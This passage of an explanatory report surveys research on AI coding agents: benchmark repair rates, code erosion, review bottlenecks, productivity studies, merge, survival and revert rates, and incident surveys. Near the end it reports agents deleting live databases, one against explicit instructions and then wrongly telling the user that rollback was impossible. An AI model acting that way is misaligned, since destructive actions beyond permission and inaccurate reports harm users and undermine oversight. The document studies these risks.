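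In FeatureLoop, 733 stages were still failing after the agent's first response, and agents got only 113 of them (15.4%) fully working within two revisions. The second revision accounted for 18 of these. A stage counted as fully working only if every requirement so far worked, so fixing the reported fault was often not enough. When agents fixed an individual requirement, another was still failing 21% of the time.

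The overall recovery rate of 15.4% understates how well agents made repairs on most tasks. Nine tasks in TypeScript, a language common in web applications, account for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents recovered only 14 of those. They recovered 26% of the failed stages in the remaining tasks.

Of the requirements that worked at one stage and were tested again later, 11.4% had stopped working. All 57 of GPT-6 Astra's working requirements continued to work, while 13 of Grok 4.6's 46 did not. In NextChat, a chat application, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a correction, then introduced an error that stopped the feature from running. It spent the remaining stages adding code for profiles, launching, status and themes to the broken feature, and finished with one requirement out of six.

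Feng and colleagues examined all 263 runs that failed even with corrections. In 75.3% of them, the agent either never tried the feature the way a user would or tested a substitute. One agent tested an internal data-merging function and saw it work, but the live service was still using the old code. This resembles the misplaced trust in tests that Cuadron and Gupta found, but here a user had usually told the agent that something was wrong.

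There were nine tasks that no model completed. In about a third of those failures, different parts of the program held conflicting versions of the same information. An agent that tests and repairs only one part will neither find nor fix the conflict.

### Code that becomes harder to change

Some damage doesn't show up in any test of behaviour, because a program can work correctly while becoming so tangled that every later change takes longer. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured this by having agents write programs from scratch and then extend them, so that each agent had to build on its own decisions about how to organize the code. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 steps. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python code, and later has to add other programming languages and more complicated searches.

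Orlanski and colleagues define two measures of quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns. Erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. Each function has a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and loop. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with complexity above 10.

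Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The main function of one program by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 lines to 240, partly because the agent wrote nearly identical code for each of seven options. Across the benchmark, agents' code had an average erosion of 0.68 and verbosity of 0.44, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 human-written Python projects, where both rose much more slowly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because people working on established projects also spend time tidying up, while the agents were told only to solve the problem.

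No model got through every step of any problem. GPT 5.5, the newest and best of the 15 models tested, passed all the tests at 14.8% of steps. At 66.8% of steps, it passed the tests for behaviour that the description stated or showed, so many of its failures involved details it had to infer. The average cost of a step more than doubled between the start of a problem and the end.

These results seem to conflict with Cuadron and Gupta's finding that agents' code is nearly as good a foundation as human code. But their agents started from a structure that people had designed, and the study left out projects where the agent never produced correct code. Orlanski and colleagues didn't test agents on the later steps with clean code, so their results don't show how many of the failures the tangled code caused. Both findings could be true if tangled code makes changes more expensive well before it makes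 them fail.

Asking for better code helped only at the start. Instructions that listed bad habits to avoid lowered GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but across the models tested they did little to slow the decline in code quality from one step to the next. GPT 5.5 also passed fewer steps with these instructions, 18 instead of 29.

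## Human review as the costly check

Many companies let programmers merge a change only after a colleague has read and approved it. The review takes up part of the colleague's working day, and the programmer may not get a decision until the following week.

Agents have sharply increased the number of changes waiting for approval. They started over 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026). Early in the year, engineering directors began saying that the bottleneck had moved from coding to review, Gergely reports in *The Pulse*. A Google team that works alongside agents had the same experience, according to *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026). These two accounts are impressions, but economists have since measured the change in two large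 studies.

### What happened when firms adopted agents

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026) followed work from the first lines of code to the finished product using records from Jellyfish, whose software shows companies what their engineering teams are doing. The records combine activity on GitHub and similar services, tasks tracked in Jira, calendars, staff lists and the use of three AI coding tools.

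Chen and Stratton used staggered difference-in-differences, a method that relies on firms adopting agents at different times. They compared the change at firms that had just adopted agents with the change over the same period at firms that hadn't, because a before-and-after comparison alone would include the effects of other things that changed over those months. If code output rose by 50% at the adopters and by 10% at the others, the estimated effect of agents would be roughly 40 percentage points.

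This works only if the two groups would otherwise have developed in the same way. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long a firm spends on security checks, legal approval and small pilots, and that this has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

The August 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper covered 718 firms, with data ending in March. Agents increased lines of code by 30%, but Chen and Stratton found no significant increase in finished work and could rule out an increase larger than 12%. The result became widely known through headlines such as Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026).

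The version of 14 November softens that conclusion. It covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, with data up to August 2026. Woodruff (2026) reports these results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, a newsletter article about the revised paper.

| Measure | Change after adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
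| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait before a reviewer starts | +59.9% |
| Length of the review itself | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Firms with agents therefore seem to finish more work, but the increase is less than a third of the increase in code. The higher estimate may reflect better agents, since the new data cover five more months, but the set of firms also changed, so it's hard to be sure.

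Resolved issues (tasks listed in Jira) measure output better than lines of code because an issue counts as resolved only once the code is in use. The count would still understate progress if agents let firms take on bigger tasks. Chen and Stratton checked for this in the August version by predicting how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

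### Why approval takes longer

Reviewers have more pull requests to review, and each one takes longer. Size explains little of the extra time per pull request, because if code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, the average pull request grew by only about 6%.

Chen and Stratton's explanation is that agents also lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. In the August version of their paper, a larger share of pull requests needed revisions after firms adopted agents. That fits METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the agent-written changes that pass the tests. However, the drop in quality is part of Chen and Stratton's economic model, and they didn't grade the code itself.

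Stricter rules could also slow approval, even when the code is no worse than before. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed worked at a company where AI-generated code changes had caused outages. The company now requires a senior engineer to approve any AI-generated code.

Firms responded by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff reports Chen and Stratton's estimates that coding labour fell by 22.7% and review labour rose by 43.4%. A rough calculation from these estimates and the output figures suggests that each hour of coding produced about 86% more code, while each hour of review covered about 5% fewer pull requests.

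Hiring more reviewers is slow because a good reviewer usually has to know the code already. People familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of the reviews in the study. AI review tools haven't removed the problem. Although 79.1% of the firms had adopted them, people still did most of the reviewing.

Woodruff expected most teams to cope by approving changes without reading them properly. He changed his mind after seeing longer reviews, more comments and a steady number of bug reports, and he now thinks review is slow because it is working. This is plausible, but as he points out, firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. The study also has no data on outages, and bug reports can arrive long after the merge.

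Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, reported results closer to what Woodruff originally expected. Awan followed 669 developers in 103 code repositories and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same thing happened among 228 developers in repositories without agent activity, so a before-and-after comparison alone can't show that agents caused the change.

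AI may still have contributed to the trend, because developers in the comparison group may have used it without leaving a visible trace. The two studies also covered different groups, and a company's senior engineers may respond to a large number of pull requests differently from the reviewers in Awan's sample.

Chen and Stratton also used their model to project the next five years. If review continues at its present pace, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as quickly as coding, output rises by 341.4%. These simulated results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Woodruff worries that the size of the difference will push managers to cut back on review, because the approval time on a dashboard falls whether reviewers become more efficient or stop reading.

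### From lines of code to releases

The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), follows more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub who started using one of three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete suggests code while the developer types, supervised agents work while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work alone until they return a pull request.

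Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier. They avoided comparing developers within the same year because someone who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. They took their main estimates from weeks 21 to 30 to exclude the first burst of activity, when people were trying out a new tool.

The table shows the estimated increase from each generation. People who adopt a newer tool usually keep the older ones, so the last column adds the three effects together and gives the result as a multiple of the original level.

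| Weekly measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | 1.3 times |

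The cumulative rise is 180% for commits but only 50% for projects and 30% for releases, the numbered versions that a project publishes for its users. Demirer and colleagues give no separate figure for autonomous agents' effect on releases because these agents can't publish a release themselves.

The steepest drop comes before a pull request is opened. Developers changed 17.3 times as many lines of code but opened only 2.5 times as many pull requests, so colleagues' reviews can't explain that part of the drop. The developer's own checking may explain some of it, as may agents' tendency to use more lines than a person would for the same job. Reviewing, merging, and decisions about what to publish and when affect the later drop, from 2.5 times as many pull requests to 1.3 times as many releases.

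### Why the gain shrinks at each stage

Demirer and colleagues treat software production as a chain of stages, each combining the output of the previous one with new effort. People have to get lines of code to work together in a file, review pull requests and prepare releases. If a tool speeds up only the first stage, the people at the next stage receive more material but have no more time to deal with it. They pass on only part of the gain, and the stage after that loses part of what is left.

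Suppose the output of one stage grows by a factor A while effort at the next stage stays the same. In their model, the next stage's output then grows by a factor of

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ measures how much the stage's output responds to a small increase in the material it receives. If θ is 0.5, 1% more code leads to about 0.5% more output. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra material can make up for a lack of effort. If σ is zero, extra material can't make up for it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, which is low.

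The next table applies this to a stage where θ is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration. The last column uses a σ of 1 for comparison.

| Output of the previous stage | Gain at this stage if σ = 0.25 | Gain at this stage if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 21% | 41% |
| Grows tenfold | 26% | 216% |
| Grows without limit | 26% | No limit |

With the lower value, a tenfold increase in code produces little more than a doubling, and unlimited code adds only 26%. A second stage of the same kind reduces that 26% to 10%.

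Another assumption in the model is that AI-written work counts only once a person has reviewed it. If a developer can review only five pull requests a day, a sixth adds nothing. Better agents can still help by producing work that takes less time to review.

The model also predicts that a tool increases final output more if it helps at a later stage, because fewer stages remain to shrink the gain. Autonomous agents partly fit this prediction. They open pull requests themselves, and they raised the number of pull requests by 72%, about twice their effect on commits.

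Demirer and colleagues derived the estimate of 0.25 from the shrinkage, so it shows how strong a human bottleneck would have to be to cause that shrinkage, but is not independent evidence that the bottleneck exists. They also held effort at the later stages fixed to keep the mathematics manageable, whereas the firms in Chen and Stratton's study moved people into review.

### What the comparisons leave open

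Some of the shrinkage may come from what Demirer and colleagues counted. Their counts of projects and releases don't rise when a developer gets twice as much done on one project or puts twice as many new features in one release, so finished work could have grown by more than 30%. Some releases may also have come later, since the increase built up gradually over the 30 weeks.

The figures for releases also cover fewer people than the figures for commits. Demirer and colleagues measured each developer's percentage change from their own earlier average, which can't be calculated for someone who published nothing in the weeks before adoption. The release figures therefore include only about 12% of the agent users in the commit figures. AI tools had smaller effects on more active developers, so a difference between the two groups could be mistaken for a loss between stages. However, Demirer and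 colleagues found that the effects shrank in the same pattern among developers at different levels of activity, which makes this less likely to be the main explanation.

Neither Demirer and colleagues nor Chen and Stratton could assign tools at random. People often try a new tool when they are about to start a busy period, and would have written more code anyway. To estimate this effect, Demirer and colleagues applied their method to Docker, a non-AI program that packages software so it runs the same way on any computer. Commits rose by 23% among people who adopted it. Part of that rise may be Docker's real benefit, so they treat 23% as the most that timing alone could explain. The 109% increase for supervised agents is far above that limit.

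Comparisons between tools are less reliable. Releases rose by 29% among people who adopted Claude Code and hardly at all among those who adopted Codex, but the method can't separate the effects of the tools from differences between the people who chose them.

Similarly, Chen and Stratton's method can't separate the effect of adopting agents from the effects of other changes firms made at the same time, such as introducing a new approval rule. It can show that approval slowed after adoption, but not how much of the delay came from poor code.

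The two studies also cover different kinds of software. Demirer and colleagues used public projects and say their data miss most software that companies build for their own use. Chen and Stratton's data are strongest on that kind of software. Both studies found that finished work grew much less than code, so the pattern probably isn't limited to one kind of project.

Neither directly measures whether the extra software is any good. Demirer and colleagues looked for indirect evidence in four marketplaces, including Apple's App Store and Google Play. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge, a site for free software. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a larger share of them now fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to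 discover them.

### METR's randomised trials

METR has run two randomised trials with experienced open-source developers, which avoids bias from who chooses to use AI and when. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long each took. These times include any time the developer spent checking the AI's work, but they don't show how long other people took to approve the change.

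The first trial ran from February to June 2025, and the second began that August with newer tools. METR (2026) reports the following changes in the time a task took. A minus sign means developers were faster with AI.

| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

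The first result surprised many people, including the developers, who thought that AI had made them about 20% faster. The later results suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero, so the second trial alone doesn't establish this. The returning group also had only 10 people, compared with 47 newcomers.

METR believes the second trial probably understates the benefit. By late 2025, many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them by hand. One described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the developers and tasks that AI was likely to help most. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier.

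Other problems arose after METR had assigned the tasks. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Agents also made time harder to measure, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. Some developers reported that the finished work differed in quality, for example in how many tests they wrote, so the times with and without AI were not always for equivalent work.

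METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that the trial is very weak evidence of how much. A speedup is compatible with Chen and Stratton's longer approval times, because a developer can finish a task sooner and then wait longer for a colleague to read it, especially if the colleague is also receiving more changes from everyone else.

### Inside the AI companies

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, even though AI companies have early access to the strongest models and many of the people who know best how to use them. At most about 12% of changes came from a fully agentic workflow, and people may have reviewed many of those too. The 88% includes changes that needed one short correction as well as changes that needed a day of help.

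Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out how much more research this represents, but others at METR disagree with his analysis.

Kwa's simplest model assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has sped up only coding. Research output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This estimate changes little under different assumptions about how well code can substitute for other work. If AI speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5.

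These estimates hold only if a line of code is worth as much as it was before. In METR's first trial, developers who did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when it was allowed. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4 and Kwa's estimate to about 2. Researchers may also be writing code they wouldn't have bothered with before. Kwa has seen this at METR, where someone built a tool just to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks.

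Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. In late 2025, when AI probably already wrote most of the merged code, the amount merged per person was 2.5 times the old level. It rose to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models don't seem wordy enough to account for that rise. The objection about barely useful code is harder to dismiss, because faster agents make such code easier to produce.

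Anthropic's own estimate, from April 2026, sounds more cautious. The company said AI was well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress, and that the gains were mostly in engineering, not research judgement. Kwa sees no contradiction, because overall progress also depends on computing power, which faster programming doesn't increase.

The eightfold increase counts against the strictest version of the bottleneck argument. If coding was once half of the work and the other half set a hard limit, code output could at most double, since researchers would have no use for more. With σ at 0.3, a limit nearly as tight as the one Demirer and colleagues estimated, Kwa calculates that Anthropic's researchers would have to write code 114 times as fast as before and spend only 3.5% of their time on it to produce eight times as much. Kwa finds this implausible and puts σ at 0.5 or more.

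The two values of σ aren't directly comparable, because Kwa's describes how a researcher divides time between coding and other work, while Demirer's describes the stages from code to release. Kwa's calculation also assumes that researchers spend their time where it is most productive. If they write a lot of code because it has become easy or fun, merged code could grow eightfold even with a tight bottleneck elsewhere.

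All this code passed whatever review Anthropic requires, but the total doesn't show how closely anyone read it. Kwa suggests that once agents write code fast enough, researchers may no longer have time to read any of it.

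## Agent code after it is merged

Many open-source projects merge agents' code without visible review. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. Someone may still have read the code before it reached GitHub, for instance in the agent's chat window. If nobody did, any faults are now part of the project. Researchers have started to look for these faults by tracking what happens to the code after it is merged.

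### How often projects merge agents' changes

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 ordinary ones by the same people in the same 157 projects. The projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others, typically taking about an hour for either kind. Among the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the Claude Code ones and 58.5% of the ordinary ones had no further commits before merging. When the Claude Code pull requests needed more work, the most common reason was a bug.

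A much larger sample gives less favourable results. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by five agents in fairly popular projects, which merged 71.5% of them. Codex wrote nearly two thirds of the pull requests. The projects merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests, but only 51% of those from the other four agents combined.

Projects merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. Errors in documentation are easy to spot and do little harm, but a reviewer may have to run a program under realistic conditions to tell whether a change made it faster.

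Ehsani and colleagues then read 600 of the rejected pull requests to find out what had gone wrong. In 38% of them, no person had engaged with the change. Another 23% duplicated work in another pull request, and 17% failed the project's automatic build or tests. Reviewers had identified wrong or incomplete code in only about 6%, but much of the remaining code had never been assessed, so this figure doesn't show that it was good. Watanabe and colleagues had the same difficulty, since 64% of the rejected Claude Code changes had no explanation for the rejection.

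*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) covers 8,106 bug-fix pull requests involving AI agents. Among those closed without being merged, 18.1% failed tests, 15.3% were incorrect or incomplete, and only 2.1% failed to build. For another 22.1%, a different pull request had already fixed the problem.

### Why merge rates are hard to compare

Claude Code's merge rate was 83.8% in Watanabe's sample and 59.0% in Ehsani's. Part of the difference may come from pull requests that were still open, which Watanabe and colleagues left out and Ehsani and colleagues counted as not merged. Among the 8,106 bug fixes, leaving them out raises the merge rate from 65% to 71%.

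The two samples also contain different people. Watanabe and colleagues kept a Claude Code pull request only if they could match it with an ordinary one by the same author in the same project, and they dropped the 176 that had no match. This rule favours regular contributors, who know what the maintainers want and may have permission to merge their own work.

*Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) collected about 110,000 pull requests from June to August 2025, including those in obscure projects. In this sample, projects merged Claude Code's and Codex's changes more often than people's. However, three quarters of the Codex changes were in projects with no stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. Many of these projects probably have one developer, who both requests and accepts the changes. The typical merged Codex pull request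 was open for half a minute.

Merge rates also leave out more failures for some products than for others. Codex opens a pull request only after its user approves the change, while GitHub Copilot can open a draft by itself. Suppose each agent makes 100 changes, of which 50 are good, and Codex's users discard 40 of the bad ones before opening a pull request. If projects merge only the good changes, Codex's merge rate is 50 out of 60, or 83%, and Copilot's is 50 out of 100, or 50%, although the two agents are equally good.

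People also choose which tasks to delegate. Watanabe and colleagues found that 18.8% of the merged Claude Code changes involved tests, compared with 4.5% of the ordinary ones, and that refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) was also more common. Corrections that a developer makes to the agent's code before the first commit don't appear on GitHub, so the 54.9% of changes that seem to have needed no revision may include many that a person had already repaired.

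This selection helps explain why merge rates are high even though METR found that maintainers would reject about half of agents' changes that passed tests. METR's reviewers saw the agents' attempts without a developer first choosing the better ones or cleaning them up.

### Measuring whether code lasts

A merged change may still need replacing the following week. Popescu and colleagues therefore took 1,560 commits by each of five agents and another 1,560 by people, all from merged pull requests, and compared each with a later version of the code. They did this over periods of three days, one week and three weeks, using three measures:

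- The survival rate is the share of added lines that are still there, unchanged, in the later version.
- The churn rate is the number of lines that later commits added or altered in the same files, divided by the total number of changed lines.
- The deletion rate is the same calculation for lines that later commits removed.

The agents' code was less stable on all three measures. After three days, nearly half of the human commits still had every added line intact, and the share was lower for every agent over every period. The differences were small, though. Popescu and colleagues measured them with Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a randomly chosen agent commit scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, minus the chance that it scores lower. For survival, it ranged from −0.05 to −0.14, so even for the least stable agent, the human commit scored higher only 14 percentage points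 more often than the agent's did.

Some of this rewriting may have happened before the merge. Popescu and colleagues usually started from the first commit in each pull request to be sure that the agent had written the code. Corrections that a reviewer requested before accepting the change could therefore count against the code's survival, even though review is meant to produce such corrections.

High churn does not necessarily mean that code has defects. A developer who extends a successful feature rewrites some of its lines, and a formatting tool can alter a whole file without changing what the program does. New projects change quickly whether people or agents write them, and agents do much of their work in small, new projects. Low churn can also be a bad sign, because code tends to stay unchanged when nobody uses it or developers are afraid to modify it.

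### One set of code, 88 analyses

Other researchers have found that agents' code lasts at least as long as people's. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, tested how much of this disagreement comes from differences in method. They compared agents' code with people's in 88 defensible ways, using 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests.

The researchers treated Devin, to which developers delegate whole tasks, separately from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which people supervise to varying degrees. In 42 of 44 estimates for the supervised agents, the agents' code lasted longer than people's. Copilot accounted for most of this advantage, and many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

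Rahman and colleagues' results for Devin depended on their method. When they compared code across projects and treated every line as independent, they found in 15 of 22 analyses that people rewrote Devin's code sooner. But one commit often changes many lines of a project together, so a thousand lines may provide little more evidence than one. After allowing for this, they found the difference in only 3 of the 22 analyses, about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random. When they compared code only within the same projects, they found no difference in any analysis.

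Such results can depend on a single pull request. One contained 41.7% of all Devin's lines, and hardly anyone had changed them since. The rewriting rate for Devin's lines was about 10% lower than for human lines with that pull request included, but 42% higher without it.

Rahman and colleagues also applied an approximation of Popescu's method to their own data. After three weeks, lines of code written by Cursor, Claude Code and Devin had survived less often than lines written by people, while lines written by Codex and Copilot had survived more often. When they compared agents with people within the same project, only Copilot's advantage remained. Popescu's result may therefore reflect which projects people use agents in more than how well agents write code, although the two datasets differ too much to settle this.

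Changing the definition of churn can reverse a ranking. Claude Code had particularly high churn in Popescu's study but the lowest of any group, people included, in Kraishan's *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). Kraishan counted later commits to the file that a pull request had changed most and divided by the number of lines it changed. A single later commit therefore gives the typical Claude Code pull request, with 495 changed lines, a score of 0.2 per hundred lines, and the typical human one, with 52, a score of 1.9.

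### Counting bug fixes

Bug fixes are better evidence of defects than code changes in general. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed every line added to 182 active projects between May 2025 and May 2026, and classified the commits that later changed or removed it. The overall rate of change was 11% higher for agents' lines than for people's in the same projects, a difference that could easily be chance. The rate of corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, was 49% higher, with a confidence interval from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's.

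This result depends on identifying bug fixes correctly. Xia and Miller sorted commits mainly by file type and by words in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases. When Rahman and colleagues ran a similar analysis on their own data, agents' code had a 32% lower corrective rate with labels based mainly on keywords, but a 37% higher rate with labels from language models. Neither difference was statistically significant. They also found that the language models agreed with human labels much better than keywords did, which is some reason to prefer the result less favourable to agents.

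Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked whether each later fix repaired the earlier change. They looked for pull requests within 30 days that were labeled as bug fixes and edited at least one of the same files. Two people judged a sample of these. A language model classified the rest, and its labels matched people's about as closely as people's matched each other's. In the full agent sample, 22.9% of merged pull requests had a possible fix, but only 4.5% had one judged to repair the earlier change. Counting every later fix to the same file would therefore have overstated the rate about fivefold.

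Over the period when the two groups could be compared, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests needed a verified fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The risk is clearly higher for agents in relative terms, but the difference is little more than one extra fix per hundred merged pull requests.

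Both rates leave out faults that nobody noticed within a month. Cuadron and Gupta's agents left most of their test failures unfixed through as many as 20 requests, and faults could easily go unfixed in a project that nobody is watching. A low rate of fixes can mean that the code is good or that few people are using it.

Agents do much of the repair work themselves, with 69.6% of verified fixes opened by the same agent that made the original change. Rahman and colleagues found that people made 87.7% of later commits that modified agents' code, but most of those commits weren't bug fixes. An agent's name on a fix doesn't show who discovered the fault, because a person may have noticed it and told the agent to repair it.

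Review before the merge may reduce later work. Xia and Miller found that in projects that merged more pull requests without review, agents' lines were rewritten more often relative to people's. The ratio of the two rewriting rates was about 6% higher for each additional ten percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. This doesn't show that skipping review caused the extra rewriting, and the six project characteristics they examined together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

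The security findings conflict. Xia and Miller's scanner flagged serious weaknesses 51% more often per line in agents' code than in people's. Kraishan used simpler text patterns and found at least one suspicious construct in 2.9% of agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. For instance, agents left passwords in the code less often. Neither method can show whether an attacker could exploit what it finds.

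### How often projects take changes back

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Unlike ordinary rewriting, it usually means somebody regretted the change. Kraishan searched for reverts in the 90 days after each merge. The table shows these results alongside merge rates and Rahman's three-week survival figures. The three columns use different subsets of the same public collection of pull requests.

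| Author | Pull requests merged | Lines unchanged after three weeks | Pull requests with a revert in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 82.6% | 93.2% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 77.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 81.8% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 88.6% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 96.1% | 12.5% |
| People | 76.4% | 91.7% | 11.5% |

Copilot had the lowest merge rate and the highest survival rate. This may be because strict reviewers rejected the changes that would have needed rewriting. If so, an agent's merge rate is a poor indicator of the quality of its merged code.

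Only Codex and Devin had revert rates significantly different from people's. Kraishan's method probably overstates the rates for everyone, because it looks for revert messages on the most-changed file, and those reverts may concern someone else's change. Busy files will therefore appear to have more failures. The agents in this table are 2025 versions.

Company data give far lower rates. In the July 2026 edition of *AI Engineering Trends*, Jellyfish grouped more than a thousand companies by how many of their engineers used AI tools at least three days a week. Revert rates were 4% to 8% higher in the other groups than in the group with the fewest such engineers. That is a difference of only 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, which implies that companies revert about one pull request in 200.

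The companies with the most frequent users also merged 67% more pull requests per engineer. Each pull request was only slightly more likely to be reverted than before, but the two increases together imply roughly 75% more reverts per engineer, which means more work for whoever handles failed releases.

Jellyfish sells software for measuring how companies use AI, so it benefits when companies adopt these tools and want proof that they work. Its figures compare whole companies, which differ in many other ways, and they don't separate agents' changes from people's. Jellyfish says the gap widened recently because reverts fell in the lowest group, not because they rose in the others. Still, the small gap fits Chen and Stratton's finding that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents.

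Most of these companies don't seem to have handed review over to AI. In Jellyfish's August edition, agents accounted for 48% of pull requests at the top adopters, but at the median company 0.7% of merged pull requests were reviewed only by AI. The August edition no longer reports revert rates.

### What engineering leaders report

Surveys of managers are much more alarming. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies with complex, critical software. In July and August 2026, 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Over 90% had seen code reach live systems with serious defects, poor optimisation or faults that testing had missed.

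Undo, which sells debugging tools, paid for the survey. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) names Coleman Parkes as the polling firm and describes Undo as focused on using AI to find the root causes of faults. Undo stands to gain if companies believe that AI has made debugging their main problem.

The 81% can be true even if agents' code is very reliable. If a large company merges 10,000 AI-assisted changes in six months and one in 5,000 causes an incident, it has an 86% chance of at least one incident. Showing that AI increased the danger would require comparing AI-related incidents with those from code written without AI. As more code comes from AI, more incidents will involve it, even if the total stays the same.

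The leaders also estimated that their engineers spend 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Stokel-Walker gives no earlier figures, and programmers spent much of their time debugging long before AI. If AI makes writing code faster, debugging will take up a larger share of the work even if it takes no longer.

The leaders estimate that 35% of AI-generated code goes live before their teams fully understand it, which is more worrying. The figure is a guess about something hard to measure, but a team that doesn't understand its code will probably take longer to repair it during an outage.

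### When a mistake can't be undone

Developers can usually revert a bad code change, but that doesn't restore data the change destroyed. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent not to make any changes. The agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried Replit's rollback feature and it worked. Replit responded by keeping development databases separate from live ones.

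Lemkin was lucky that the agent was wrong about the rollback. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database, and backups recovered only part of it. The Cursor agent's deletion that April took nine seconds, so a person watching would have had little chance to step in.

Retrying is no longer free in these conditions. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, does permanent damage with probability d, and otherwise fails harmlessly, so that the agent can try again. The chance that it eventually succeeds without doing any damage is

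p / (p + d)

If p is 80% and d is 1%, this is 98.8%, but over 100 such tasks the chance of at least one disaster is 71%. Extra attempts don't help, because each one also risks damage.

| Success per attempt (p) | Damage per attempt (d) | Chance of at least one disaster in 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 71% |
| 95% | 1% | 65% |
| 80% | 0.1% | 12% |

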